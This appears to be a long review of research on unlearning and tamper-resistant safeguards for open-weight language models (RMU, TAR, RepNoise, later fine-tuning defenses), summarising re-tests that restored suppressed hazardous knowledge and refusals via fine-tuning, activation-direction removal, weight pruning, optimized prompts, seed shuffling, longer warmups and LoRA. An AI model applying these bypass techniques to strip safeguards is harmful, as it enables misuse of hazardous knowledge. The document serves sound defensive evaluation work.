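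The exclusion is defensible for a company that runs unlearning as the last step, after any customer fine-tuning. RMU needs at most a few hundred training updates, so repeating it for each customized model is probably affordable. But the main results come from applying RMU to models as their developers released them, so they don't show how well it works on a model that a malicious customer has just fine-tuned.

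The paper did claim to cover jailbreaks, but its evidence on them was thin. Li and colleagues ran the GCG attack on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. They also trained probes to read the right answer from the model's internal activity, but these did only slightly better than guessing. On this basis, they called RMU robust in the introduction and wrote that probes and adversarial attacks could not recover the knowledge.

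### Getting the knowledge back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full access to the weights. They acknowledged that RMU's threat model covered only black-box access, but they wanted to know whether the method had removed the knowledge from the model at all. They tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they trained two other versions of Zephyr-7B, one with NPO, an unlearning method that pushes a model away from particular answers, and one with DPO, a common training method that they used to teach refusals on the same subjects.

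The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| What the attacker did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removed certain directions from the internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleted a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
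| Added an optimized text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The ten fine-tuning examples came from material that unlearning is supposed to preserve, such as general biology, so they contained little or no information about the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning on them still restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and general knowledge scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

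Łucki and colleagues removed RMU's protection entirely, without any training, by removing directions from the unlearned model's internal activity. They compared the activity of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, found the average difference at each layer, and subtracted it while the unlearned model ran. Since this changes no weights, it can hardly have taught the model hundreds of facts about biology. Accuracy also rose by 24 points when the team deleted the 0.9% of weights that seemed most responsible for RMU's effect, and deleting weights is even less likely to add knowledge.

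The optimized text is most relevant to the original paper's claims because Li and colleagues had cited GCG's failure as evidence of robustness. Łucki and colleagues found that the noise RMU adds to the model's internal activity also disrupts the standard GCG search. They adapted the search to RMU, tuned it on six questions, and found a single text that raised accuracy across the biology set from 29.9% to 53.9%. Obfuscated gradients had similarly made image defenses look more robust than they were.

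This result doesn't show that a customer typing into a private model could do the same, because the search needs the model's weights. Łucki and colleagues report that another team's black-box prompting recovered only moderate amounts of knowledge. The text that produced the best multiple-choice scores also did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation, and someone planning an attack needs usable explanations rather than multiple-choice answers.

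NPO withstood every attack in the table better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge more, from a score of 58.1% to 52.1%. All four attacks recovered more hazardous knowledge after RMU than after ordinary refusal training, which undercuts the main reason for preferring unlearning to refusals.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

A model would score near 25% on a multiple-choice test if it had never read about the subject, or if it stored the facts but couldn't use them. The test can't distinguish the two because it measures only the probabilities of the letters A to D at the end of the computation. RMU alters three layers and leaves the other weights unchanged, including many that may store the facts. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

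Their probes were supposed to detect hidden knowledge, but they have a similar weakness. Łucki and colleagues found that the right answer becomes readable around layer 19 of the original Zephyr model, and RMU disrupts that model earlier, at layer 7. The answer probably never forms in the unlearned model's activations, so a probe can't detect it, even though the weights that would produce it are still there.

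Fine-tuning can reveal hidden knowledge, but it can also teach a model new information. If a team trains a model on hazardous biology and its score rises, the model may have retained the facts or learned them again during training. The appendix test in the WMDP paper, which used the forget set itself, can't distinguish between these explanations. Feng, Xu and colleagues make this criticism more generally in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, and they question the conclusion that unlearning is usually shallow.

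Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to address this problem. They split the facts that a method was supposed to have removed into two parts, chosen so that nobody could work out the second from the first. The attacker trained the model on the first part, then tested it on the second. For example, learning half of a list of unrelated people's birthdays would not help anyone guess the rest, so if a model's answers about the other half improve after training, the model must still have stored those birthdays.

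Training on the accessible facts recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. This is strong evidence that the methods, including RMU, had mostly hidden the information. Many unlearning tests teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that this can make a method look more robust than it would be on facts learned during pretraining, the long initial training on large amounts of text in which models usually acquire hazardous knowledge.

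The criticism by Feng and colleagues therefore justifies discounting tests that train on the forbidden material, but it applies much less to this design or to attacks that change no weights. Work on image classifiers also supports the finding about unrelated data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained unlearned classifiers only on images they were meant to retain, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%.

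An attacker who can restore the knowledge with ten harmless examples needs only a copy of the weights and a little computing time. If the model had to be retrained on hazardous documents, the attacker would first have to find them, and might then have less use for the model.

Multiple-choice scores are still standard. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, measures accuracy on WMDP and starts from the same Zephyr-7B model. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares thirteen unlearning methods for AI agents, criticizes methods that change the weights for assuming that a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. It adds that methods that leave the weights alone and intervene as the model runs may suppress the answers while the knowledge stays intact.

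### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

If training can't reliably remove knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. Li and colleagues had considered filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data but objected that attackers could put the information back by fine-tuning. RMU turned out to be even more vulnerable to fine-tuning, since attackers could restore the information without having to supply it. Experiments were needed to find out how much fine-tuning a filtered model could withstand.

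O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats, then trained several models from scratch on what was left. The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, about the size of Zephyr. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on biological-threat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, withstanding more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* reports that most existing methods struggle to survive more than a few dozen steps. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

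The attacker in these experiments had far more training data than ten harmless examples, including text on the subject that the filter had removed. Filtering probably holds up better because there is little stored knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover, so the attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning. The test by O'Brien and colleagues is also demanding by the standard that Feng and colleagues set, because new information in the training data would make a safeguard look weaker. The filtered models resisted anyway.

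Filtering has drawbacks that unlearning avoids. A developer must decide what to remove before the most expensive part of training, and can't apply filtering to an existing model. A much larger model might also infer more from the remaining text, so it might not resist as well as a model of this size. But for open-weight models, the alternatives are poor. EleutherAI, which led the work, argues in its *Deep Ignorance* post that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people use a model through interfaces that its developer monitors.

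O'Brien and colleagues state the main limitation of their ICLR 2026 paper in its abstract. The filtered models lack the dangerous knowledge, but they can still use it when somebody puts it in the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other defenses. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine, so filtering protects most when the hazardous information is hard to find elsewhere.

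## TAR and RepNoise: two safeguards against fine-tuning

Filtering can't protect a model that already exists, so its developer needs a safeguard that keeps working after somebody downloads the weights and trains them further. Researchers call this tamper resistance. Two methods from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, were meant to provide it. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Qi had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning and refusals, and one co-author, Carlini, had worked on the re-tests of image defenses.

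Qi and colleagues chose these two methods because their developers had clearly defined their threat models and described when the defenses would fail. This openness made the methods easier to test, and the re-test could stay close to the attackers the developers said their defenses covered.

### How RepNoise works

Rosati and colleagues presented RepNoise (Representation Noising) at NeurIPS 2024. It is meant to remove harmful information from a model's internal representations so that a little fine-tuning can't bring it back.

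As Qi and colleagues describe the method, it trains the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term is the model's error in predicting ordinary text, and keeping it low preserves the model's normal abilities. The second is the same kind of error on harmful questions and answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The last term gives the method its name:

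$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal representation of a harmful text $x$, and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is random noise drawn from a bell curve. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. Training reduces this divergence at every layer, so the representations of harmful text increasingly resemble noise.

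Rosati and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the 2023 study, ten such examples had been enough to undo much of the same model's refusal training.

### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described it in a series of preprints titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). ICLR published a revised version in 2025 with the same title and method but different claims about how much fine-tuning the safeguard can survive. In the main experiments, the researchers try to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they measure success with the multiple-choice questions of the WMDP benchmark.

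TAR's first stage, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise and the unlearning method RMU. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and pushes the model's representations of hazardous text toward these vectors. This reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Random Mapping alone gives little protection against fine-tuning, which brought accuracy back to 61.6% on average.

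The second stage is meant to make the suppression last. In each of 750 rounds, the training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. At intervals during the attack, it uses other hazardous text to check how much the model has recovered and calculates how the attacked weights would have to change for the attack to fail. It then applies that change to the weights from before the attack, along with a correction that preserves performance on ordinary text.

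Applying the change to the earlier weights is a shortcut. An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead assumes that a small shift in the starting weights shifts the attacked weights by the same amount. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

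where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the different simulated attacks. For biology, the team gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

How well TAR resists an attack depends heavily on how $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ defines the attacker's failure. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this produced a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered. They instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. By the end of training, the simulated attackers made no progress at any point in their 64 steps.

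The team also built a version of TAR that protects refusals, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against this version and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama-3 model. Before tampering, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR version and 14.7% against the ordinary model. Qi and colleagues left this version out of their re-test because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

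### What the developers covered and excluded

In both threat models, the attacker has the weights and the developer can do nothing after release. RepNoise covers attackers who fine-tune the model but not those who edit the weights in other ways, such as pruning, which deletes some of them. Rosati and colleagues tested it at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and acknowledged that high rates could break the defense. The threat model did not formally include the limit on learning rates, so readers had to find it in the experiments and the discussion of limitations.

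TAR's stated threat model is broader. It gives the attacker "unrestricted access" to the weights and assumes only that the attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model. But all the tests use fine-tuning, and the limitations section leaves other kinds of tampering to future work. The ICLR version also explicitly excludes jailbreaks, which the second preprint's threat model does not do.

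Leaving out pruning could matter a lot, since deleting under 1% of the weights had restored much of the knowledge that RMU suppressed. But Qi and colleagues found failures without using pruning. They attacked the models that the two teams had released, mostly with the teams' own data and settings, and checked their implementations with the teams. Most of the failures they found therefore involved attackers that the teams had claimed to defend against.

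### Five runs instead of one

The smallest change was to shuffle the attacker's training data. The RepNoise code always presented the examples in the same order, and the model always chose its most probable next word when answering, so the attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times with the original code. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same fine-tuning. With shuffling off, they reproduced the result that Rosati and colleagues had reported, which was only one of many that the same attack could have produced.

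TAR had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues repeated three 1,000-step attacks that its developers had used. The developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the original Llama-3 model's accuracy. The developers' figures again fell within the range of the new results.

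Tamirisa and colleagues later found a reason for this in their software. A data-loading tool had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training. TAR had in effect been trained against the test, although the developers thought they were varying it. A reader of the first preprint could hardly have noticed the error, and a reviewer would have had to run the code with the data shuffled differently to find it.

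A simple example shows how much a single run can hide. Suppose a fine-tuning attack succeeds in one run out of five. A team that runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and reporting that the safeguard held. But an attacker can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

The calculation is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts, but retrying is even easier here. The attacker has a private copy of the model, so nobody can notice the failed attempts or block them. The WMDP questions are public, so the attacker can also score every copy and keep the best one. Even an evaluation with five runs would miss a weakness of this size about a third of the time, since $0.8^5\approx 0.33$.

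Averaging over runs can hide a successful attack. If four runs leave accuracy at 25% and the fifth raises it to 65%, the average is 33%, which looks like a fairly good defense. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because defenders can't control which seed an attacker uses. The ICLR version of the TAR paper repeats each attack three times but reports the average.

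### A standard trainer and a gentler start

RepNoise's developers had written their own fine-tuning program for the attack, which mistakenly trained the model to predict every token in each example, including the question and the padding that fills out short examples. Part of the training therefore went toward predicting padding. Qi and colleagues next ran the same attack with a widely used trainer from the company Hugging Face and trained only on the answers. With the same data and learning rates, the attack made the protected model as harmful as the unprotected one, and did so more consistently.

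They also found that 75.3% of the questions in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used both to train the defense and to attack it, so it isn't obvious which side the overlap helped. A further test on 699 questions that neither side had seen gave much the same result, with no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models. The overlap was a flaw in the original test, but it does not explain why the defense failed.

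For TAR, the standard trainer also made attacks more reliable, and a small change to the learning rate schedule helped even more. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate gradually over a 30-step warmup and then held it constant. It succeeded in only some runs. Qi and colleagues extended the warmup to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually. With the same number of steps and amount of computation, the attack recovered most of the biology accuracy in every run.

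Qi and colleagues chose a longer warmup after looking at how the failed attacks went wrong. When someone starts to fine-tune a TAR model, the first gradients are extremely large. They suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that the model breaks and the attack never recovers. A longer warmup avoids this by keeping the first steps small. TAR's protection may therefore depend on making the start of fine-tuning unstable, much as some image defenses had depended on obfuscated gradients. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected the earlier method because it disturbed only the first steps of an attack.

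Results in the ICLR version fit this explanation. At the learning rates used in TAR's training, most attacks left biology accuracy near 25%. A learning rate ten times smaller than the lower of these also keeps the first steps small, and with it accuracy rose to about 60%.

An attacker who followed ordinary practice might have used a long warmup without knowing about TAR, and so defeated the safeguard by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves used 100 warmup steps to train several of the safeguards they compared with TAR, because that setting had worked best.

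TAR's developers had already found that another ordinary technique, LoRA, worked against it. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and it is popular because this requires less memory. The second preprint states that TAR is not robust to LoRA. In the ICLR version, the two LoRA attacks raised biology accuracy to 68% and 62%, compared with 70.5% for the model without any safeguard.

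Qi and colleagues object to how little these failures affected the headline result. The preprint averaged over 28 attacks, of which only two used LoRA, while 20 fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. Such an average depends on how many variations of each attack the authors include, and it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who can pick the attack that works.

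### What the original tests didn't measure

The next problem appeared without any fine-tuning. The first biology model that the TAR team released scored 24.0% on the standard WMDP test, which asks each question without conversational formatting. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual conversation format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, accuracy rose above 45%. Adding only the start-of-text marker to the bare questions raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

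This is hard to call a jailbreak, since it asks the question in the expected format. The low score had come partly from the test format. The TAR team traced the problem to contaminated training data. The conversations meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology TAR was meant to suppress, so training had protected some of that knowledge too. The team cleaned the data and trained a second model, which it announced on the project's code page on October 14, 2024. Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the format no longer raised the second model's score, and they used that model for their main fine-tuning tests at the developers' request.

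The second model's fault was that it often couldn't answer harmless biology questions. When asked what microbiology is, it produced unrelated word fragments in several languages. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions with GPT-4o and used GPT-2, a small older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers, which is higher for less natural text. It was 3.8 for the original Llama-3 model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

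Both TAR models had also lost abilities unrelated to biology. The table gives Qi and colleagues' results. They tried each TAR model with two prompt formats and reported the more favorable result.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school math problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
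| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests obeyed (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests obeyed (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The developers had used MMLU to check that the model kept its general abilities, and by that measure the loss was moderate. But MMLU only requires choosing among four letters, while a math problem requires several lines of coherent text, so a model that often writes gibberish can do reasonably well on MMLU and fail almost completely at math. The TAR paper's abstract says the method preserves "benign capabilities", so these results bear directly on its claims.

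The last two rows show that suppressing dangerous knowledge weakened the model's ordinary refusals. This is probably the same side effect that the 2023 study found with everyday instructions. A developer who released such a model to reduce one kind of misuse could make other kinds easier.

### Recovery from harmless data

Rosati and colleagues described RepNoise as removing harmful information, and TAR's developers presented their main version as a form of unlearning. Qi and colleagues tested these claims with harmless data, much as Łucki and colleagues did for RMU. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful questions or answers. One experiment used ordinary instructions, and another trained the model to act as a completely obedient assistant. Either set restored most of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions, and took about as much computation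 as the original attacks.

This result is weaker evidence against RepNoise's robustness than the shuffling test, because Rosati and colleagues had warned that the method might work only against data similar to their training data, and the harmless examples were not similar. But the result undercuts their explanation that the method works by removing harmful information.

For TAR, the harmless data came from the biology text that the method was supposed to preserve. Fine-tuning on this text with the longer warmup restored most of the accuracy on the hazardous questions. In some runs, training on biology alone also restored accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity, which the biology safeguard had also reduced. That knowledge must still have been in the model, as it was after RMU.

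The TAR team had tried a similar attack and got the opposite result. In the ICLR version, 500 steps on harmless data with no warmup left biology accuracy at 24%. In another test, fine-tuning on economics raised the model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score by only two points. TAR may therefore survive some ordinary customization by people who aren't trying to remove it. That would be useful, but it is a much weaker claim than saying TAR resists attackers.

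### How TAR's claims changed

Comparing the second preprint with the ICLR version shows how the developers revised their claims.

| | Second preprint (2024) | ICLR version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning survived, according to the abstract | "Thousands" of steps | "Hundreds" of steps |
| Example of a reasonable attack in the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Jailbreaks in the threat model | Not mentioned | Excluded |
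| Attacks tested for biology | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Average biology accuracy after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Average biology accuracy after attack, RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |

The two attacks that disappeared were the longest, at 5,000 steps each. The preprint had called one of them its strongest attacker and cited both as evidence of robustness. The abstract's conclusion also became more cautious, going from saying that tamper resistance "is a tractable problem" to saying that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". The preprint described the loss of general knowledge as a modest trade-off, while the ICLR version reports an average loss of 10.6 percentage points.

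Tamirisa and colleagues explain part of this in an appendix note to the ICLR version. They credit Qi and colleagues with finding that TAR's robustness at 1,000 steps depends on how the data is shuffled, and they confirm it with their own experiments. They then report that protection against nearly all their attackers is consistent across shuffling orders for 500 steps. They also thank several members of the re-testing team for discussions. The shorter limit therefore has a documented source outside peer review. They don't mention the ICLR reviewers in the note. The reviewers may have asked for other changes, such as explicitly excluding jailbreaks, but the paper contains no evidence that they did.

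When Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR, they attacked it for 1,000 steps, which was within the preprint's threat model but is twice as long as the example in the ICLR version. These attacks are part of the reason the scope was narrowed, but someone who read only the ICLR version might conclude that they had always been outside it.

The 500-step limit makes the claim more accurate than the earlier one, but an attacker has no natural reason to stop there. Anyone who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000, which takes twice as long on the same hardware. The limit reflects how long TAR tends to withstand fine-tuning, not how many steps a realistic attacker could run. Even within 500 steps, 8 of the 26 attacks in the ICLR version raised biology accuracy above 40%, and four of those reached 60% or more. Two others reached about 52% using a learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts.

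The ICLR version describes a drawback that the preprint didn't mention. When TAR resists fine-tuning meant to restore hazardous knowledge, the attacked model usually loses its general knowledge too. The developers regard this as the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that legitimate users' fine-tuned models might also perform badly if their training data happened to contain some of the suppressed material.

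### The case for TAR as early progress

Tamirisa and colleagues say that attackers can eventually get around TAR, that nobody can recall a model after releasing its weights, and that tamper resistance should supplement other protections. Their main claim is that progress is possible on a problem some researchers considered hopeless. They argue that no method before TAR had given language models of this kind substantial protection against tampering.

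Their experiments partly support this view. Although the simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps, the resulting model resisted many attacks of 500 steps. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also made the protection last longer, so a developer with more computing power might do better. Eighteen of the 26 biology attacks left the model's accuracy at 30% or below. When used on a model protected by RMU, nearly all of the same attacks restored most of the suppressed knowledge.

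The team also showed that it could repair a known weakness. Earlier versions of TAR failed against an attack that trained the model on hazardous text and then on harmless text. After the team added a similar attack to the simulated attacks, average accuracy under this attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The team suggests that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way, but did not show this for LoRA. Each repair also depends on developers finding the attack before release, because they can't update copies already downloaded.

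Qi and colleagues accept that both methods were useful early efforts, that future versions might be more robust, and that the current ones may make attacks harder in some cases. They object to broad claims based on tests of a few settings. They think a safeguard that withstood only accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning would still be valuable, if its developers stated that limit.

TAR probably doesn't add much to the computation an attacker needs in practice. Qi and colleagues estimate that a LoRA attack takes about a fifth less computation than the corresponding attack that changes all the weights, and the LoRA attack worked more reliably. An attacker who started with LoRA would have recovered most of the biology knowledge without noticing the safeguard.

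## Later fine-tuning defenses: longer training and attacks without training

Researchers kept developing fine-tuning defenses after TAR and RepNoise failed, and most later defenses used the same basic threat model. Their developers tested them against a fixed fine-tuning run, choosing the loss, the amount of data and the range of settings in advance. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025. Four appeared in 2026, at ICLR, AAAI and ACL, a year after ICLR published Qi and colleagues' re-test of TAR and RepNoise.

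A test that uses a fixed fine-tuning run doesn't cover attackers who train for longer or who bypass the safeguard without training the model. Several teams tested both kinds of attacker in 2026.

### Four templates and the attackers they assume

Someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants it to answer harmful requests and to stay competent enough for the answers to be useful. A defense can try to prevent either. Zloczower and colleagues call defenses that try to stop a model from learning harmful behavior "anchoring". "Self-destruction" defenses let the model learn the behavior but are meant to make its general abilities collapse as it does. Twelve of the fifteen defenses mainly use anchoring, while CTRAP, SEAM and SDD use self-destruction.

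The survey reduces the fifteen methods to four formulas. Each formula starts from a standard training loss, $A$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. The terms each formula adds to $A$ show what kind of attacker the developers had in mind.

Six defenses, including Vaccine and VAA, try to keep the model safe when something disturbs it:

$$\lambda\,C(\theta)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}A(\theta+\delta)$$

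Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\delta$ is a disturbance from an allowed set $\Delta$, and $C$ is the model's error on ordinary tasks. This setup is close to the bounded attack on image classifiers, except that the disturbance affects the model's weights or internal activity instead of pixels. It assumes the attacker can change the model only by a limited amount, but fine-tuning has no such limit.

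The second formula is a general version of RepNoise's training loss:

$$A(\theta)+\alpha\,P(\theta)-\beta\,H(\theta)$$

$H$ is the model's error on harmful answers, and the penalty $P$ falls as the model's representations of harmful text lose their useful structure. An attacker must then work with the representations the model has at release, but nothing in the formula prevents further training from restoring that structure.

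TAR, Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack during training and penalize the result:

$$A(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta')$$

The penalty $R$ depends on what the developers want from the attacked weights $\theta'$. Booster penalizes any progress toward harmful answers, which makes it an anchoring defense. CTRAP trains the attacked model to reply to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so that an attack destroys the model's usefulness. The assumed attacker takes only as many steps as the simulation does, which is 64 for TAR and one for Booster and CTRAP.

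SEAM and SDD build a link between harmful learning and damage to ordinary abilities, without simulating an attack:

$$A(\theta)+K(\theta)$$

The term $K$ uses harmful and ordinary examples to link learning harmful behavior to losing general ability. SEAM shapes the weights so that a training step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Undoing this is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Both defenses assume an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful examples, and both depend on the link surviving that training.

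The groups are less distinct than the formulas suggest. For example, the survey's table lists a defense called AntiDote with the bounded disturbances, while the text discusses it with the simulated attacks. But all fifteen defenses prepare the model for a limited attacker before release, and nothing maintains the protection afterwards.

This argument gives a reason to expect every such defense to fail eventually, but no way to predict how soon. TAR often withstood several times as many training steps as its simulated attacks used, so only experiments can show how far protection extends.

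### Three epochs of the same attack

The fourth version of the survey paper, from October 2026, has a new title and a narrower question. The question is now what happens if the attacker changes only the length of training. Researchers who test image defenses have long run a similar check by doubling the number of attack steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run fine-tuned the model on 9,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, using LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and had already worked against TAR. A run made three passes (epochs) through the data, or 3,375 steps. For comparison,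 the team attacked the undefended models the same way.

They tested each model at 21 points during the attack. A judge called StrongREJECT scored, from 0 to 1, how useful the model's replies to 1,000 other harmful requests would be to someone making those requests. They measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

Harmfulness increased from start to finish in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. Three epochs of training had erased almost all of the difference the defenses made.

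The results for individual defenses varied more than the average suggests. All the examples in this table are from the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

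VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception, since its harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. However, VAA had already lowered Zephyr's general ability by about 24 points, from 66.4%, before any attack. StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless replies, and a model that has lost this much ability may write harmful replies that are of little use. On Qwen3, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness but reduced general ability to about the level of guessing, so an attacker would have gained little from that model.

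Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a rise in all 72 runs is easier to produce than it first appears. They think a practical defense can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough. By that standard, a defense that eventually fails may still be worth having if it makes the attack much more burdensome.

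The comparison with undefended models is better evidence on this point. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. Most of these defenses therefore added little to the amount of training the attack needed. This also complicates the paper's account of how protection erodes under continued training, because many defended models had little protection left after the first epoch.

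The experiment has other limits. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed, although Qi and colleagues had shown how much the seed can matter. This probably makes the defenses look stronger, since an attacker who tried several seeds might have done better, and it makes small differences between the defenses unreliable. None of the six defenses tries to remove harmful information as RepNoise does. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, but the team adapted it to preserve refusals, so its failure here is weak evidence of how well it serves its original purpose.

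Some of the fifteen methods also come from work on fine-tuning services, where a company can screen the data and limit the training. An attack with 9,000 harmful examples goes well beyond what such a company would allow, so the results don't refute every claim the methods' developers made. They do show that these defenses offer little lasting protection to a model anyone can download.

### Scoring the whole attack

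A defense that holds for 400 steps and then collapses is better than one that collapses after 50, but a test that looks only at the end would rate them the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that takes the whole attack into account. At each step $t$, they multiply safety by capability and then add up the results over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

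Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a model from scoring well by becoming useless. The published scores amount to averages over the attack, so they fall between 0 and 1.

Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked eleven models for 500 steps and measured them every 100 steps. TAR came last with a score of 0.145, and an undefended Phi-3 model from Microsoft came first with 0.358. The attack stayed within the 500 steps that the ICLR version of the TAR paper gives as an example. TAR kept the hazardous knowledge suppressed, with an average safety of 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Random guessing would get about 75% of four-option questions wrong, and TAR got 92% wrong, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer.

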